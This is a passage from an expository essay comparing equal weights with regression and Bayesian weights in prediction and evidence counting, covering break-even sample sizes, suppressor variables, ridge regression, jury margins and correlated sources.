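| 0 and .50 | .083 | .021 | 25% |
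| −.25 and .25 | .021 | .021 | 100% |

The middle row allows up to 11 cues, but equal weights now lose a quarter of the explained variance. In the last row the equal weight is zero, so the prediction is the same for everyone. Wainer would have excluded that case because he required the direction of each cue to be known, but it shows why the absolute loss is a poor measure of the damage. Rozeboom preferred correlations for a related reason. With a single cue, changing the weight from .9 to .8 increases the squared error but doesn't change the validity.

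Wainer's assumptions don't support his further claim that the expected loss is much smaller if the cues are correlated. When two cues are positively correlated, errors in the same direction on both weights cause a larger loss than they would with uncorrelated cues, and errors in opposite directions cause a smaller one. If the errors are independent and average zero, these effects cancel, and the expected loss is still k/48. Positive correlation does raise the variance explained. Two cues with a correlation of .5 explain 79 per cent on average instead of 54, so the loss falls from 8 per cent of the explained variance to 5. But three cues can have weights of this size only if their mean correlation is no more than about .125.

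So Wainer was right that equal weights often lose little accuracy, but the theorem supports this only for two or three cues. He also concluded that prediction hardly ever calls for unequal weights, a stance he admitted was extreme and said Green had warned him against. According to de Rooij and colleagues, Robert Pruzek and Frederick replied in 1978 that equal weights help only in very limited situations. Part of that disagreement concerns weights that have to be estimated. When the weights are known, Rozeboom's formula is a better guide than either generalisation, because it calculates the loss from how unequal the best weights are and how strongly the cues correlate with one another.

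### When the weights do matter

Equal weights do worst when cues are negatively correlated. Adding such cues cancels most of their variation, so a small change in the weights can reorder the cases. McClelland gives an example with two cues that have a correlation of −.93 and best weights of .75 and .25. Equal weights then capture only 12 per cent of the variance in the best sum, compared with 80 per cent if the cues were uncorrelated. Ignoring the lesser cue would work better than equal weights, as it does at this correlation whenever the other cue's best weight is above .58. For uncorrelated cues, the threshold is .71. Correlations this negative are normal among options that trade one advantage for another.

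With many cues, the correlations among them can't all be strongly negative, but even weakly negative correlations can make equal weights do much worse than the best weights. The mean correlation among eight cues can't be lower than −.14. At a mean of −.11, Einhorn and Hogarth's formula gives a worst-case correlation of .17 between the unit-weighted sum and the best weighted sum.

Negative correlations can also be hidden, as with *suppressor variables*. In the classic case, a cue has no correlation with the criterion but improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another cue. Suppose a written test of mechanical skill also measures reading ability, which doesn't matter for the job. A reading test wouldn't predict job performance by itself, but subtracting some of the reading score from the mechanical score would leave a purer measure of skill.

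Newman distinguishes two other kinds of suppression. A *net* suppressor correlates positively with the criterion and with the other cues, yet its best weight is negative. In *cooperative* suppression, cues that each predict the criterion correlate negatively with one another, and the best weight for each is higher than its own validity would suggest. Newman considered the classic and cooperative kinds very rare in behavioural science but thought that net suppressors might be fairly common.

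In one of Newman's examples, three cues all correlate .50 with one another, and two have a validity of .50 while the third has a validity of zero. The best weights are .5, .5 and −.5, which give a validity of .71. Adding up all three cues gives .41, and leaving out the third gives .58. Equal weights would be optimal if the third cue had a minus sign, but its zero correlation with the criterion gives no reason to choose that sign. Newman simulated this pattern and eight like it in samples of 25 cases, a size at which regression estimates its weights badly. Regression still had a smaller average error than unit weights in eight of the nine patterns.

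Suppressors make Dawes's condition of conditional monotonicity harder to meet than it looks. A cue's sign must match its direction when the other cues stay fixed, which can differ from its direction overall. An expert who knows that people with high scores on some scale are more often psychotic may still not know whether to add or subtract the scale once four others are in the formula. Scores on the MMPI's clinical scales tend to rise together, so subtracting two of them, as Goldberg's formula does, creates negative correlations with the rest. This may be one reason the maximum was much less flat for the psychiatric patients than for the students.

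The other likely reason is the weak scores among the 11. If cues are uncorrelated, adding a new one raises the validity of a unit-weighted sum only if its own validity is more than about half the average validity of the cues already there.

The more a cue overlaps with the others, the higher its validity must be to improve an equally weighted sum. In another of Newman's examples, two cues have validities of .81 and .74 and correlate .45 with each other. Their sum has a validity of .91, almost the same as with the best weights. A third cue has a validity of .47, but it correlates .50 and .43 with the other two and adds almost no new information. Including it at equal weight lowers the sum's validity to .84. It would need a validity of at least .63 to improve the sum.

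Wainer recommended dropping such cues, and suggested finding them by running a regression and looking for small weights. This is sensible, but it requires known outcomes, as Goldberg's choice of five scores did, so it loses much of the simplicity of equal weights.

Giving a cue the wrong sign does more harm than leaving it out. Suppose that five uncorrelated cues deserve equal weight and one of them has the wrong sign. Their sum then has a correlation of only .60 with the correctly signed sum, compared with .89 if the modeller had left that cue out. With ten cues, the figures are .80 and .95. Wainer advised discarding any cue whose direction is unknown. For uncorrelated cues of equal importance, including a doubtful one improves the expected correlation only if its sign has more than about a three in four chance of being right.

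## When the weights must be estimated: sample size, noise and error

A regression estimates its weights from a sample, and a different sample would have given different weights. Statisticians divide the resulting error into *bias* and *variance*. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the results from many samples. Variance is the scatter of the separate results around that average. If the true relation is a weighted sum, regression weights have no bias, but they vary a great deal between small samples. Unit weights are fixed in advance, so they have no variance, but they are biased whenever the best weights are unequal.

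A method with some bias can predict better than one with none. Darlington showed this for a single cue in 1978, in a derivation that de Rooij and colleagues reproduce. Take a regression slope that estimates the true slope b without bias and has a variance of v, and multiply it by some number c between 0 and 1. The expected squared error of the result is

c² × v + (1 − c)² × b²

The first term is the variance and the second is the squared bias. Their total is smallest at c = 1 / (1 + v/b²), which is always below 1, so the unbiased slope is never the best choice. For a cue with a validity of .30, the best multiplier is about .69 with 25 cases and .91 with 100. In practice the modeller can only guess the best multiplier, because the formula requires the true slope.

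Einhorn and Hogarth compared unit weights with regression in 1975. They pointed out that unit weights don't have to be estimated from the data, so they contain no estimation error. Unit weights also can't reverse the true order of importance of two cues, while regression in a small sample may well do so. They concluded that unit weights predict better than regression in some situations and not much worse in others.

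### The break-even sample

Fitting weights for p standardised cues to n cases adds about s² × p/n to the squared error of predictions for new cases, where s² is the variance that even the best weights leave unexplained. If the cues are uncorrelated, each fitted weight has a variance of about s²/n, and the squared errors in the p weights add up, as in Wainer's proof. Correlation among the cues makes the separate weights less certain, but mainly in combinations that hardly affect the predictions, and the total added error stays the same.

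A unit-weighted sum needs only one fitted number, the slope that converts the sum into a prediction on the criterion's scale. That adds s²/n. The sum also loses some predictable variance because its weights are equal when they shouldn't be. If this loss is B, the two methods compare as follows:

extra error with fitted weights = s² × p/n

extra error with unit weights = B + s²/n

Unit weights therefore predict better as long as

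n < s² × (p − 1) / B

With five cues and a loss of .02 (2 per cent of the criterion's variance), the break-even point depends on the noise variance s². It is 160 cases if s² is .8, which is common in psychology, but 40 if s² is .2. These are 32 and 8 cases per cue, so no fixed number of cases per cue can be right in general.

The formula is a large-sample approximation. If the cues and the criterion are normally distributed and the regression also estimates an intercept, the exact break-even point is p + 2 cases higher, or 167 and 47 cases in the example. The correction matters most when the break-even point is low.

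### Published rules

Dawes's estimate of 15 to 20 cases per cue is the best-known rule of thumb, but other simulations from the 1970s gave different figures. *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Ordinary Least Squares Versus Equal Weights* (Ayres, 2020) summarises them. Schmidt found in 1971 that fitted weights did not outperform equal ones until samples reached 200 cases. Dorans and Drasgow put the figure at about 120 in 1978. Claudy (1972) generated 18 artificial populations, and with samples of 20 cases equal weights had the highest validity in 16 of them.

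Claudy's results also show why the numbers differ. Equal weights did best at every sample size Claudy tried when the cues had similar validities and correlated between zero and .40 with one another. In those populations, B in the formula was close to zero. Fitted weights did best when the validities varied widely and B was large.

The most demanding rule comes from Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*. They drew calibration samples from large real and synthetic data sets, derived weights from each sample, and tested which weights predicted best in the full data set. They compared regression weights with equal weights and with *correlation weights*, which give each cue its own correlation with the criterion and ignore the overlap between cues. They concluded that "regression coefficients should almost never be used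 for social science predictions", and advised against them unless the error is extremely small by the standards of social science or there are more than 100 cases per cue.

Each of these rules implies a value of B. For five cues and a noise variance of .8, Dawes's older rule gives 75 to 100 cases, which is the break-even point if equal weights lose between 16 and 21 per cent of the predictable variance. The newer rule gives 500 cases, which is the break-even point only if they lose about 3 per cent, so that the equal-weight sum correlates .98 with the best one. This does happen, for example when many overlapping cues have similar importance, but it is a strong assumption about social science as a whole.

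*Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"* (2018), a statistician's write-up of a discussion group, criticises Dana and Dawes for not explaining their result against regression by bias and variance, and for testing the weights on data that included the calibration samples. That overlap can only have helped regression, because its weights fit the chance features of those cases, so it doesn't weaken the case for simple weights. The more serious complaint is that unit weights don't use the outcomes at all. Someone who keeps collecting data ought at some point to let it change the weights.

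Nelson (2018) repeated part of the study in a dissertation, *Simpler Isn't Better*, and came to nearly the opposite recommendation. When Nelson restricted the simulated populations to a range very plausible for the social sciences, equal and correlation weights could perform quite differently from what Dana and Dawes had reported. Nelson recommends giving up regression only in the rare case where a researcher has strong prior knowledge of how the variables in the model are related. The two sets of simulations differ mainly in which populations the researchers thought realistic.

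### How the simulated weights decide the winner

The designer of a simulation chooses the true correlations, which determine s² and B, so the formula can give the break-even point before the simulation starts. The table gives break-even points for three simulated populations and for the three data sets about people in which Dawes compared unit weights with regression. For Dawes's data, s² and B are rough estimates from the published validities, after the usual correction for overfitting.

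| Data | Cues | s² | B | Break-even point | Cases behind the fitted weights | Better predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawes: neurosis or psychosis | 11 | .80 | .087 | 92 | 861 | Regression |
| Dawes: Illinois grades | 10 | .59 | .057 | 93 | At most 90 | Unit weights |
| Dawes: faculty ratings | 3 | .73 | .048 | 30 | About 55 | Unit weights |
| Newman: first-semester grades | 4 | .51 | .022 | 71 | 25 to 200 | Unit weights up to 50, regression at 200 |
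| Newman: three cues, one redundant | 3 | .17 | .126 | 3 | 25 and 50 | Regression |
| Ayres: two strong cues, two weak | 4 | .75 | .057 | 40 | 150 and 200 | Regression |

The formula gets five of the six right. The exception is the faculty ratings, where regression lost despite having more than enough cases, which is another reason to attribute that result to chance. In the psychiatric data, regression needed only about eight cases per cue to outperform equal weights, and Meehl had collected 78 per cue.

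Newman gives the most detail of the critics who answered Dawes and Wainer in the late 1970s. Newman based the grades simulation on the records of 174 students and used four cues: an arithmetic test, an analogies test, high school grades and a measure of breadth of interests. The true weights were .10, .37, .30 and .16, all positive and not far apart. With 25 cases, the average squared error was .532 for unit weights and .560 for regression. With 100 cases it was .534 and .538, and with 200 regression was slightly ahead. Newman scored the unit-weighted sum by its correlation in the test sample, so there was no slope to estimate. That raises the break-even point from 71 cases to about 95, close to where the two methods crossed.

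Newman attributed the success of unit weights in small samples mainly to regression giving some weights the wrong sign. In 100 samples of 25 cases, 47 of the 400 regression weights came out negative although all the true ones were positive. Of these, 37 were for the arithmetic test and the interest measure, the two cues with the smallest true weights. Sampling variance produces such errors because the estimate of a small weight will often have the wrong sign when its standard error is large.

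In Newman's three-cue population, the redundant cue described earlier has a true weight of −.05. With 25 cases, regression's average error was .20, compared with .30 for unit weights. Newman then added increasing amounts of random error to the criterion. When the added error had a standard deviation of .2, regression did better in 86 per cent of the samples of 25. When it had a standard deviation of 1, regression did better in only 16 per cent. Newman attributed this change to outliers, but the increase in noise variance is enough to explain it. Adding error with a standard deviation of 1 raises s² from .17 to 1.17 and the break-even point from 3 cases to 19, or to 28 if the slope for unit weights is again given rather than estimated. At that noise level, unit weights were on average slightly more accurate than regression with 25 cases and slightly less accurate with 50.

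Newman concluded that unit weights are rarely appropriate. Keren and Newman went further in a 1978 paper, arguing that regression does better under a wide range of conditions, even in small samples. The formula supports these critics, and Pruzek and Frederick, when B is large. A cue whose best weight is zero or negative can lower the break-even point to a few cases. But these results don't show that such cues are typical, any more than Dana and Dawes's results show that the best weights are typically almost equal.

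Ayres tested ten populations with four cues each, drawing 1,000 samples of 150 and 1,000 samples of 200 from each population. Fitted weights did better in 16 of the 20 conditions. In the other four, all the cues had the same validity, and equal weights explained only about 1 to 2 percentage points more of the criterion's variance. When two cues had validities of .50, the other two had validities of .10, and the correlation between cues was .50, fitted weights explained 45 per cent of the variance and equal weights explained 14 per cent.

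If all the cues have the same correlation r with one another, B has a simple formula:

B = (sum of squared differences between the validities and their mean) / (1 − r)

It puts the break-even points for Ayres's eight populations with unequal validities between 5 and 58 cases. Since Ayres deliberately left out smaller samples, regression was bound to do better in all eight. Ayres's study is useful evidence for a college or an army that selects hundreds of people at a time, but it provides little evidence about a department with 40 past students.

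### Between equal and fitted weights

The choice needn't be between equal weights and ordinary regression. A modeller can average the two predictions, giving the fitted weights a share c and the equal weights the rest. By the same reasoning as for Darlington's single slope, the best share is

c = n / (n + break-even point)

In the example with five cues and a break-even point of 160 cases, an equal mixture of the two methods is best for a sample of 160. Either method alone adds .025 to the squared error, but the mixture adds only .015.

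*Ridge regression* is a slightly different compromise. It adds a small constant to each diagonal entry of the table of correlations among the cues before solving for the weights, which pulls the weights towards zero. It also has a Bayesian interpretation. Newman illustrates it with an example by Arthur Hoerl, who introduced the method in 1962. The true formula was 2X₁ + 3X₂ + 5X₃ + 10, but the correlations between the cues ranged from .92 to .98. Ordinary regression gave standardised weights of .82, −.62 and .77. Ridge regression with a constant of .1 gave .30, .09 and .55, all with the correct sign.

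Ridge regression had a smaller error than both ordinary regression and unit weights in all nine of Newman's patterns with a suppressor variable. In the grades simulation, it did worse than unit weights at 25 and 50 cases but better from 100 onwards. Much of the advantage of unit weights over ordinary regression comes from how badly ordinary regression does in small samples, so a sensible comparison today would set unit weights against ridge regression or a similar method.

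De Rooij and colleagues combined the two ideas by pulling the weights towards one another instead of towards zero. They rewrote the regression as one weight on the sum of the cues plus a departure from that weight for each cue, and penalised only the departures. A heavy penalty gives an equally weighted sum, and no penalty gives ordinary regression. They used this method to predict symptoms of depression from nine subscales of a questionnaire about how people cope with bad experiences, and found that it reduced the prediction error.

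### The region where fixed weights do better

The formula requires B, which depends on the true weights, and nobody knows those in advance. *A Geometric Analysis of When Fixed Weighting Schemes Will Outperform Ordinary Least Squares* (Davis-Stober, 2011) presents a method that doesn't require knowing them. For a given sample size, error variance and level of predictability, the method finds all the sets of true weights for which a fixed rule would have a lower expected squared error than regression. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the share of all possible true weights that these sets make up.

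With two uncorrelated cues, X and Y, a unit-weighted sum is the better choice when their true weights differ by less than √(2s²/n). On a plot of one true weight against the other, this region is a band around the diagonal of equal weights. If s² is .75 and there are 50 cases, the limit is .17. True weights of .40 and .30 fall inside the band, and weights of .50 and .10 fall well outside it. With 200 cases the limit shrinks to .09, and regression is the better choice for both pairs.

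Correlation between the cues widens the band. If X and Y correlate .50, the limit at 50 cases rises from .17 to .24. Ayres found that regression's lead grew when the cues were more highly correlated, but Ayres kept the *validities* the same while raising the correlation. Two cues that overlap heavily and still have different validities must have very different best weights, so B rises. If the best *weights* stay the same, B falls. Whether overlap is an argument for equal weights therefore depends on whether a person knows the validities or the best weights.

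Davis-Stober was extending a method that he, Jason Dana and David Budescu had published in 2010. They measured error by *risk*, the expected squared distance between the estimated weights and the true ones, and looked for the fixed weights that minimize the largest possible risk. These weights depend only on the correlations among the cues. They are the weights of the first principal component, the weighted sum that varies most from case to case for a given overall size of the weights. If all the cues have the same positive correlation with one another, the weights are equal. If instead one cue correlates .60 with each of five others, and those five correlate .25 with one another, the central cue should get about one and a half times the weight of each of the others.

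This guarantee covers the worst case and ignores any information about the validities, so it may be a poor guide when someone has good information about them. Weights that are further from the true weights can also predict better. In Newman's grades simulation with 25 cases, the squared distance from the true weights was 14 times as large for weights of 1 on every cue as for regression weights, yet the weights of 1 predicted better. Most of that distance came from the overall size of the weights, which doesn't affect a correlation. Davis-Stober, Dana and Budescu avoid this problem by using the data to set the overall size and fixing only the proportions.

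### Moving to a new setting

All these comparisons assume that the new cases come from the same population as the sample. Often they don't, as when a clinic uses a formula from another hospital or a college applies last decade's weights to this year's applicants. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, prove a result about such cases for linear models and for more flexible ones that can also fit curves, thresholds and interactions between cues.

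Suppose a flexible model fits a straight-line relation plus a curve in one hospital, and in a second hospital the curve has the same shape but only a fraction a of its height. In the second hospital, the flexible model is wrong by 1 − a times the original curve, while a linear model, which leaves the curve out, is wrong by a times the original curve. The linear model therefore predicts better there if a is less than one half, even though it fitted the first hospital worse.

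The proposition extends this to curves that change shape as well as height. If A is the average product of the two hospitals' curves divided by the average square of the first hospital's curve, the linear model has the lower squared error whenever A is below ½. The proof assumes that the cues have the same distribution in both hospitals, that the straight-line part doesn't change, and that each model has learned its part of the relation perfectly. With finite samples, the flexible model usually has the larger estimation error, which raises the limit. If its estimation error exceeds the linear model's by half the average square of the first hospital's curve, the limit rises from ½ to ¾, as long as the estimation errors are unrelated to the change between hospitals.

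A curve fitted in one setting may not hold in another, because the cues only partly reveal what matters. A test result may stand in for some unrecorded aspect of a patient's health, and the two may be related differently at a hospital with different equipment or patients. Measurement error also makes curves harder to learn. If a normally distributed cue correlates .60 with the true state behind it, the straight-line part of the relation keeps 60 per cent of its size, a quadratic part 36 per cent and a cubic part 22 per cent.

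The algebra of Lin and colleagues' proposition also covers equal weights, though they don't apply it that way. The unit-weighted sum replaces the linear model, and the departures from equal weights replace the curve. If the slope of the sum and the distribution of the cues stay the same in a new setting, but less than half of those departures carry over, unit weights will predict better there than the old regression weights, however many cases the regression used. For instance, two uncorrelated cues might have best weights of .50 and .30 in one college and .42 and .38 in another. Only a fifth of the difference between the weights carries over, so weights of .40 and .40 will predict better in the second college than the first college's exact weights.

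The protection disappears if the straight-line part changes. A cue that predicts the opposite outcome in the new hospital will harm a unit-weighted sum's predictions at least as much as a regression's. Leaving out a stable curve, however, only makes the predictions less accurate. Testing a model on randomly chosen records from the original hospital can't show which case applies, because those records share the hospital's peculiarities. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend holding back a whole hospital, region or period for the test.

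## Counting evidence when the strength of each item is known

Many judgements concern a hypothesis that is either true or false, such as that a defendant is guilty or that a patient has a disease. Bayes' rule gives the probability of such a hypothesis based on the evidence, and on a suitable scale the rule is a weighted sum. We can therefore work out what a person loses by counting the items for and against instead.

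The *odds* on a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 80 per cent is odds of 4. Bayes' rule multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio* of the evidence, which is its probability if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence came in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

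Now suppose there are several items. If they are independent of one another when the hypothesis is true, the probability of seeing them all in that case is the product of their separate probabilities. If they are also independent when it is false, the same goes for that case, and the likelihood ratio for the whole set is the product of the separate ratios. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

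log posterior odds = log prior odds + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + … + log LRₖ

Here LR₁ is the likelihood ratio of item 1, and so on. Two tests for a disease meet both conditions only if, among people who are ill, a positive result on one test does not make a positive result on the other more likely, and the same is true among people who are healthy. Such tests can still agree far more often than chance, because both respond to the disease.

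An item of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises a probability of 50 per cent to 67 per cent, but it raises 98 per cent only to 99 per cent. On the log-odds scale, both changes are increases of one bit, the unit used in Arbital's online explanation *Bayes' rule*.

Alan Turing used such logarithms for codebreaking in the Second World War. I. J. Good, his main statistical assistant in 1941, later popularised the name *weight of evidence* for the logarithm of the ratio. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, recalls that the codebreakers called the unit a ban because they entered the weights on sheets printed in Banbury. One ban multiplies the odds by 10. A deciban, which is a tenth of a ban, multiplies them by about 5/4, which Good thought was roughly the smallest change in evidence a person can perceive.

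Good's *Weight of Evidence* illustrates the method with a die that may be loaded so that it lands on six a third of the time. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die as with a fair one, so it adds 3 decibans to the evidence for loading. Any other number is four-fifths as probable and subtracts 1. Five sixes in 20 throws barely change the odds, although a simple count would be 15 to 5 against loading.

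### Equally strong items

Suppose instead that every item is right with the same probability p, whether the hypothesis is true or false. An item in favour then adds log(p / (1 − p)), an item against subtracts the same amount, and Bayes' rule becomes

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log(p / (1 − p)) × (items for − items against)

The last bracket is the count, a unit-weighted sum. It contains all the information in the evidence, and turning it into a probability requires only the prior and the common strength of the items.

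The *proportion* of favourable items therefore doesn't matter. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 for guilt with one that votes 507 to 493. The larger jury provides stronger evidence because its margin is 14 votes rather than 12. If each juror is right 60 per cent of the time and the prior odds are even, the probability of guilt is 99.2 per cent after the unanimous vote and 99.7 per cent after the split one.

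Most people would trust the 12 jurors more, and they have a reason. If 1,000 jurors were each right 60 per cent of the time, about 600 of them should vote the same way. 507 is six standard deviations below that, so such a vote is reason to doubt the 60 per cent figure. Romeijn and Atkinson show in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* that the number of items matters as well as the margin when their accuracy is unknown.

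The result also fails if jurors are better at recognising innocence than guilt, or the reverse. Suppose they vote correctly in 60 per cent of guilty cases and 80 per cent of innocent ones. A guilty vote then has a likelihood ratio of .60/.20, or 3, so it triples the odds of guilt, while an innocent vote halves them. Each pair of opposing votes multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.5, so a tie among many jurors is strong evidence of guilt. List proves in general that when the two accuracies differ, the probability of guilt at a fixed margin rises or falls steadily with the size of the jury.

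### Five unequal cues

If yes and no start out equally likely, Bayes' rule weights each independent yes-or-no cue by the natural logarithm of its odds of being right. Five cues that are right 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 per cent of the time should therefore get weights of 0.41, 0.62, 0.85, 1.10 and 1.39, so the strongest should count for more than three times as much as the weakest.

Equal weights do almost as well all the same. The majority of the five cues is right 84.0 per cent of the time, compared with 85.4 per cent for Bayes' rule and 80 per cent for the best cue alone. The cues can answer in 32 ways, or 16 if a pattern and its mirror image (with every yes and no swapped) count as one split. The majority and Bayes' rule disagree on only two of the 16:

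| Two cues on one side | Three cues on the other | Share of all cases | Probability that the two are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| .75 and .80 | .60, .65 and .70 | 3.9% | 65% |
| .70 and .80 | .60, .65 and .75 | 3.7% | 53% |

Bayes' rule favours the two cues in both rows. It gains 1.2 percentage points of accuracy from the first split and only 0.2 from the second, where the evidence is almost evenly balanced. This is another flat maximum, because moderately wrong weights change the verdict only when the evidence is fairly evenly balanced, and then neither verdict is much better than the other.

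If a cue that is right 99 per cent of the time replaces the .80 cue, the gap becomes large. The new cue has a weight of 4.60, while the other four add up to only 2.97. Bayes' rule therefore always gives the same answer as the strong cue and is right 99 per cent of the time. In a count, any three weaker cues can outvote the strong one, and accuracy is 89.5 per cent. Counting makes more than ten times as many mistakes as Bayes' rule, and using the strong cue alone would be better than counting all five.

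Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give a less extreme case with five voters, two of whom are right 90 per cent of the time and three 60 per cent. One of the better voters alone is right 90.0 per cent of the time, the majority 87.7 per cent, and a vote with log-odds weights 92.7 per cent. The weighted vote amounts to following the two better voters when they agree and letting the other three break the tie when they don't. (The weights that Shapley and Grofman print are logarithms to base 10, although they call them natural logarithms. This has no effect on the vote, because only the proportions matter.)

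Adding the same three voters therefore makes a weighted vote more accurate and an equal vote less accurate. Turing had noticed that the expected weight of evidence in favour of the truth is never negative, and Good concludes from this that acquiring more evidence helps on average. That holds for someone who weighs the evidence correctly. Someone who only counts items can lose accuracy by adding one that is true but weak, just as weakly predictive MMPI scores can dilute a unit-weighted sum.

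*Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* examines when counting gives exactly the same verdicts as the log-odds weights. With an odd number of independent cues and even prior odds, it does so if the smallest possible majority, made up of the weakest cues, still outweighs all the others. Five cues are guaranteed to meet this condition if every accuracy lies between .70 and .78. Someone who can leave out the weak items, and has no overwhelmingly strong one, may therefore lose nothing by counting the rest.

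### The base rate

A bare count omits the prior odds, which are a separate term in the sum. Suppose that the hypothesis is true in one case out of 100 and that all five of the original cues favour it. Multiplying their combined likelihood ratio of 78 by the prior odds of 1 to 99 gives posterior odds of 0.79, or a probability of 44 per cent, so the hypothesis is more likely false than true despite a count of 5 to 0. Over many cases with this base rate, following the majority of the cues gives the wrong answer 16 per cent of the time, whereas always answering no is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

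Requiring a larger margin corrects for a low base rate. If every cue is right 70 per cent of the time, a base rate of 1 per cent has the same effect as 5.4 votes against the hypothesis, so the hypothesis is more likely true than false only when the cues for it outnumber those against it by at least six. Shapley and Grofman likewise recommend a special majority when one answer is more probable at the outset, leaving the voters' individual weights unchanged.

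List argues that when jurors are equally competent, a verdict should require a fixed margin of votes rather than a fixed proportion. Ten votes out of 12 is a margin of eight, which a jury of 100 reaches at 54 to 46. Requiring five-sixths of the larger jury to agree would demand much stronger evidence than was required of the smaller one.

Ignoring the base rate is a fault of ordinary judgement as well as of counting. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (Howe, Perfors and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier research suggests people tend to give too little weight to both their prior beliefs and new evidence, though this varies by person and situation.

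### From a count to a probability

A count of 4 to 1 is better evidence than 3 to 2, but how much better can't be worked out from the counts alone. Someone with records of past cases can find out by checking how often the majority was right at each margin. For the five original cues and even prior odds, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time at 3 to 2, 93 per cent at 4 to 1 and 99 per cent at 5 to 0.

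Those percentages are correct on average, but each one combines very different cases. A 3 to 2 majority is right with a probability of 91 per cent when it consists of the three strongest cues, but only 35 per cent when it consists of the three weakest. Counting is often good enough for a doctor who only has to name the likelier diagnosis, but not for one who would operate at 90 per cent and not at 70.

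### Copied evidence

Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who buys a second copy of a newspaper to check a story he read in the first. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines many indicators to estimate whether an AI system is conscious, uses this example to explain the danger of treating correlated indicators as independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term *correlation neglect* for the general mistake of taking agreement between sources as independent corroboration.

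Bayes' rule handles the second copy of the newspaper correctly if the reader asks how probable it is *given the first*. The second copy would carry the story whether or not the story was true, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and the logarithm of that ratio is zero. Counting adds a full point for it. A person who applies the independent form of Bayes' rule without checking for independence also gives the second copy full weight, and may do worse than a person who counts.

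In a hypothetical case, one witness is right 80 per cent of the time and a second repeats what the first said. Three independent witnesses, each right 70 per cent of the time, all say the opposite. Counting gives a 3 to 2 majority against the first witness. A Bayesian who treats all five as independent multiplies odds of 4 by 4 for the first two, divides by 12.7 for the other three, and gives the first witness a 56 per cent probability of being right. Removing the copy lowers this to 24 per cent. The count reaches the right verdict because it gives the copy less weight than the mistaken calculation does.

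The error can be large even when sources don't copy one another outright. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. If they are independent, all 14 will be wrong about five times in 100 million. If they share a source of error, with a correlation of .5 between the hidden variables that determine whether each adviser is right, all 14 will be wrong about 1.5 per cent of the time, some 300,000 times as often.

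In the same model, the chance that all 14 are right is about 20 per cent. With even prior odds, the odds that a unanimous answer is correct are therefore about 13 to 1. If the 14 were independent, the odds would be more than 140,000 to 1. Agreement among three independent advisers would be about as strong evidence as agreement among these 14.

When votes are dependent, an extra vote for an answer can even make that answer less likely. In an example from Shapley and Grofman, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, nobody knows which, and the other two are each right 90 per cent of the time. If all three agree, they must all be wrong. Following the majority is right 81 per cent of the time, but following it at 2 to 1 and opposing it at 3 to 0 is right 82 per cent of the time. Because the third vote counts against the answer, no set of positive weights can produce the best rule. Such cases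 are surely rare, and the usual problem is overlap between sources. To deal with overlap, Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting the voters into blocs that are roughly independent of one another, finding the best verdict within each bloc, and then weighing the blocs as if they were single voters. Someone counting evidence can do the same by giving one point to each independent source, however many people repeat it.

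### Adding and averaging

Suppose four independent items would each raise a probability from 50 per cent to 70, so that each has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 30, which raises the probability to 97 per cent. Averaging the four probabilities gives only 70 per cent, and would still give 70 with 40 items. Averaging is right if the items all rest on the same information, as when four forecasters have read one poll, while multiplying the ratios (or adding their logarithms) is right if each item rests on separate information.

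How people combine forecasts seems to depend partly on how the forecasts are worded. In eight studies with 7,334 participants, Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, found that people tend to average numbers but are more likely to "count" words. *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022) reports that when two advisers both put the chance that a stock would rise at 60 to 69 per cent, most people gave the same range. When both advisers called a rise "rather likely", many people concluded that it was "quite likely" or "very likely".

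Either response can be reasonable, but the choice should depend on whether the advisers have separate information. According to Strueder and Windschitl, past research suggests that people are often insensitive to this, at least when the forecasts are numbers.

In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, published in March 2026, Piccione and Rubinstein removed that uncertainty by telling people that the signals were independent. They described a genetic trait that 1 per cent of newborns have and two screening tests for it. Of the babies who test positive on test A, 70 per cent have the trait, and of those who test positive on test B, 20 per cent do. They asked people how likely a baby who tests positive on both is to have the trait.

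The two percentages are posterior probabilities, so each already includes the base rate. Multiplying their odds includes it twice, and dividing by the prior odds takes one of them out again:

posterior odds = (.70/.30) × (.20/.80) ÷ (.01/.99) = 57.75

That is a probability of 98.3 per cent. Piccione and Rubinstein report that the answer surprised many of their colleagues. In their survey of students at New York University and the University of East Anglia, they replaced the 1 per cent with "a very small proportion" and accepted any answer of 91 per cent or more. Three per cent of the 93 students who were given this question answered correctly. In two variants, one with tests of 80 and 60 per cent and one about students who go on to graduate school, 1 per cent answered correctly.

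About 60 per cent of the students across the three versions used one of four simple formulas. For the 70 and 20 per cent tests, these are multiplying the percentages (14 per cent), averaging them (45), taking the larger (70), or multiplying the two chances of *not* having the trait and subtracting the result from one (76). Only about a fifth gave an answer above the larger percentage, as two independent positive tests require. The students weren't paid for accuracy, and Piccione and Rubinstein don't offer the exact shares as estimates for people in general. But so few students answered correctly that a small reward probably wouldn't have changed the results much.

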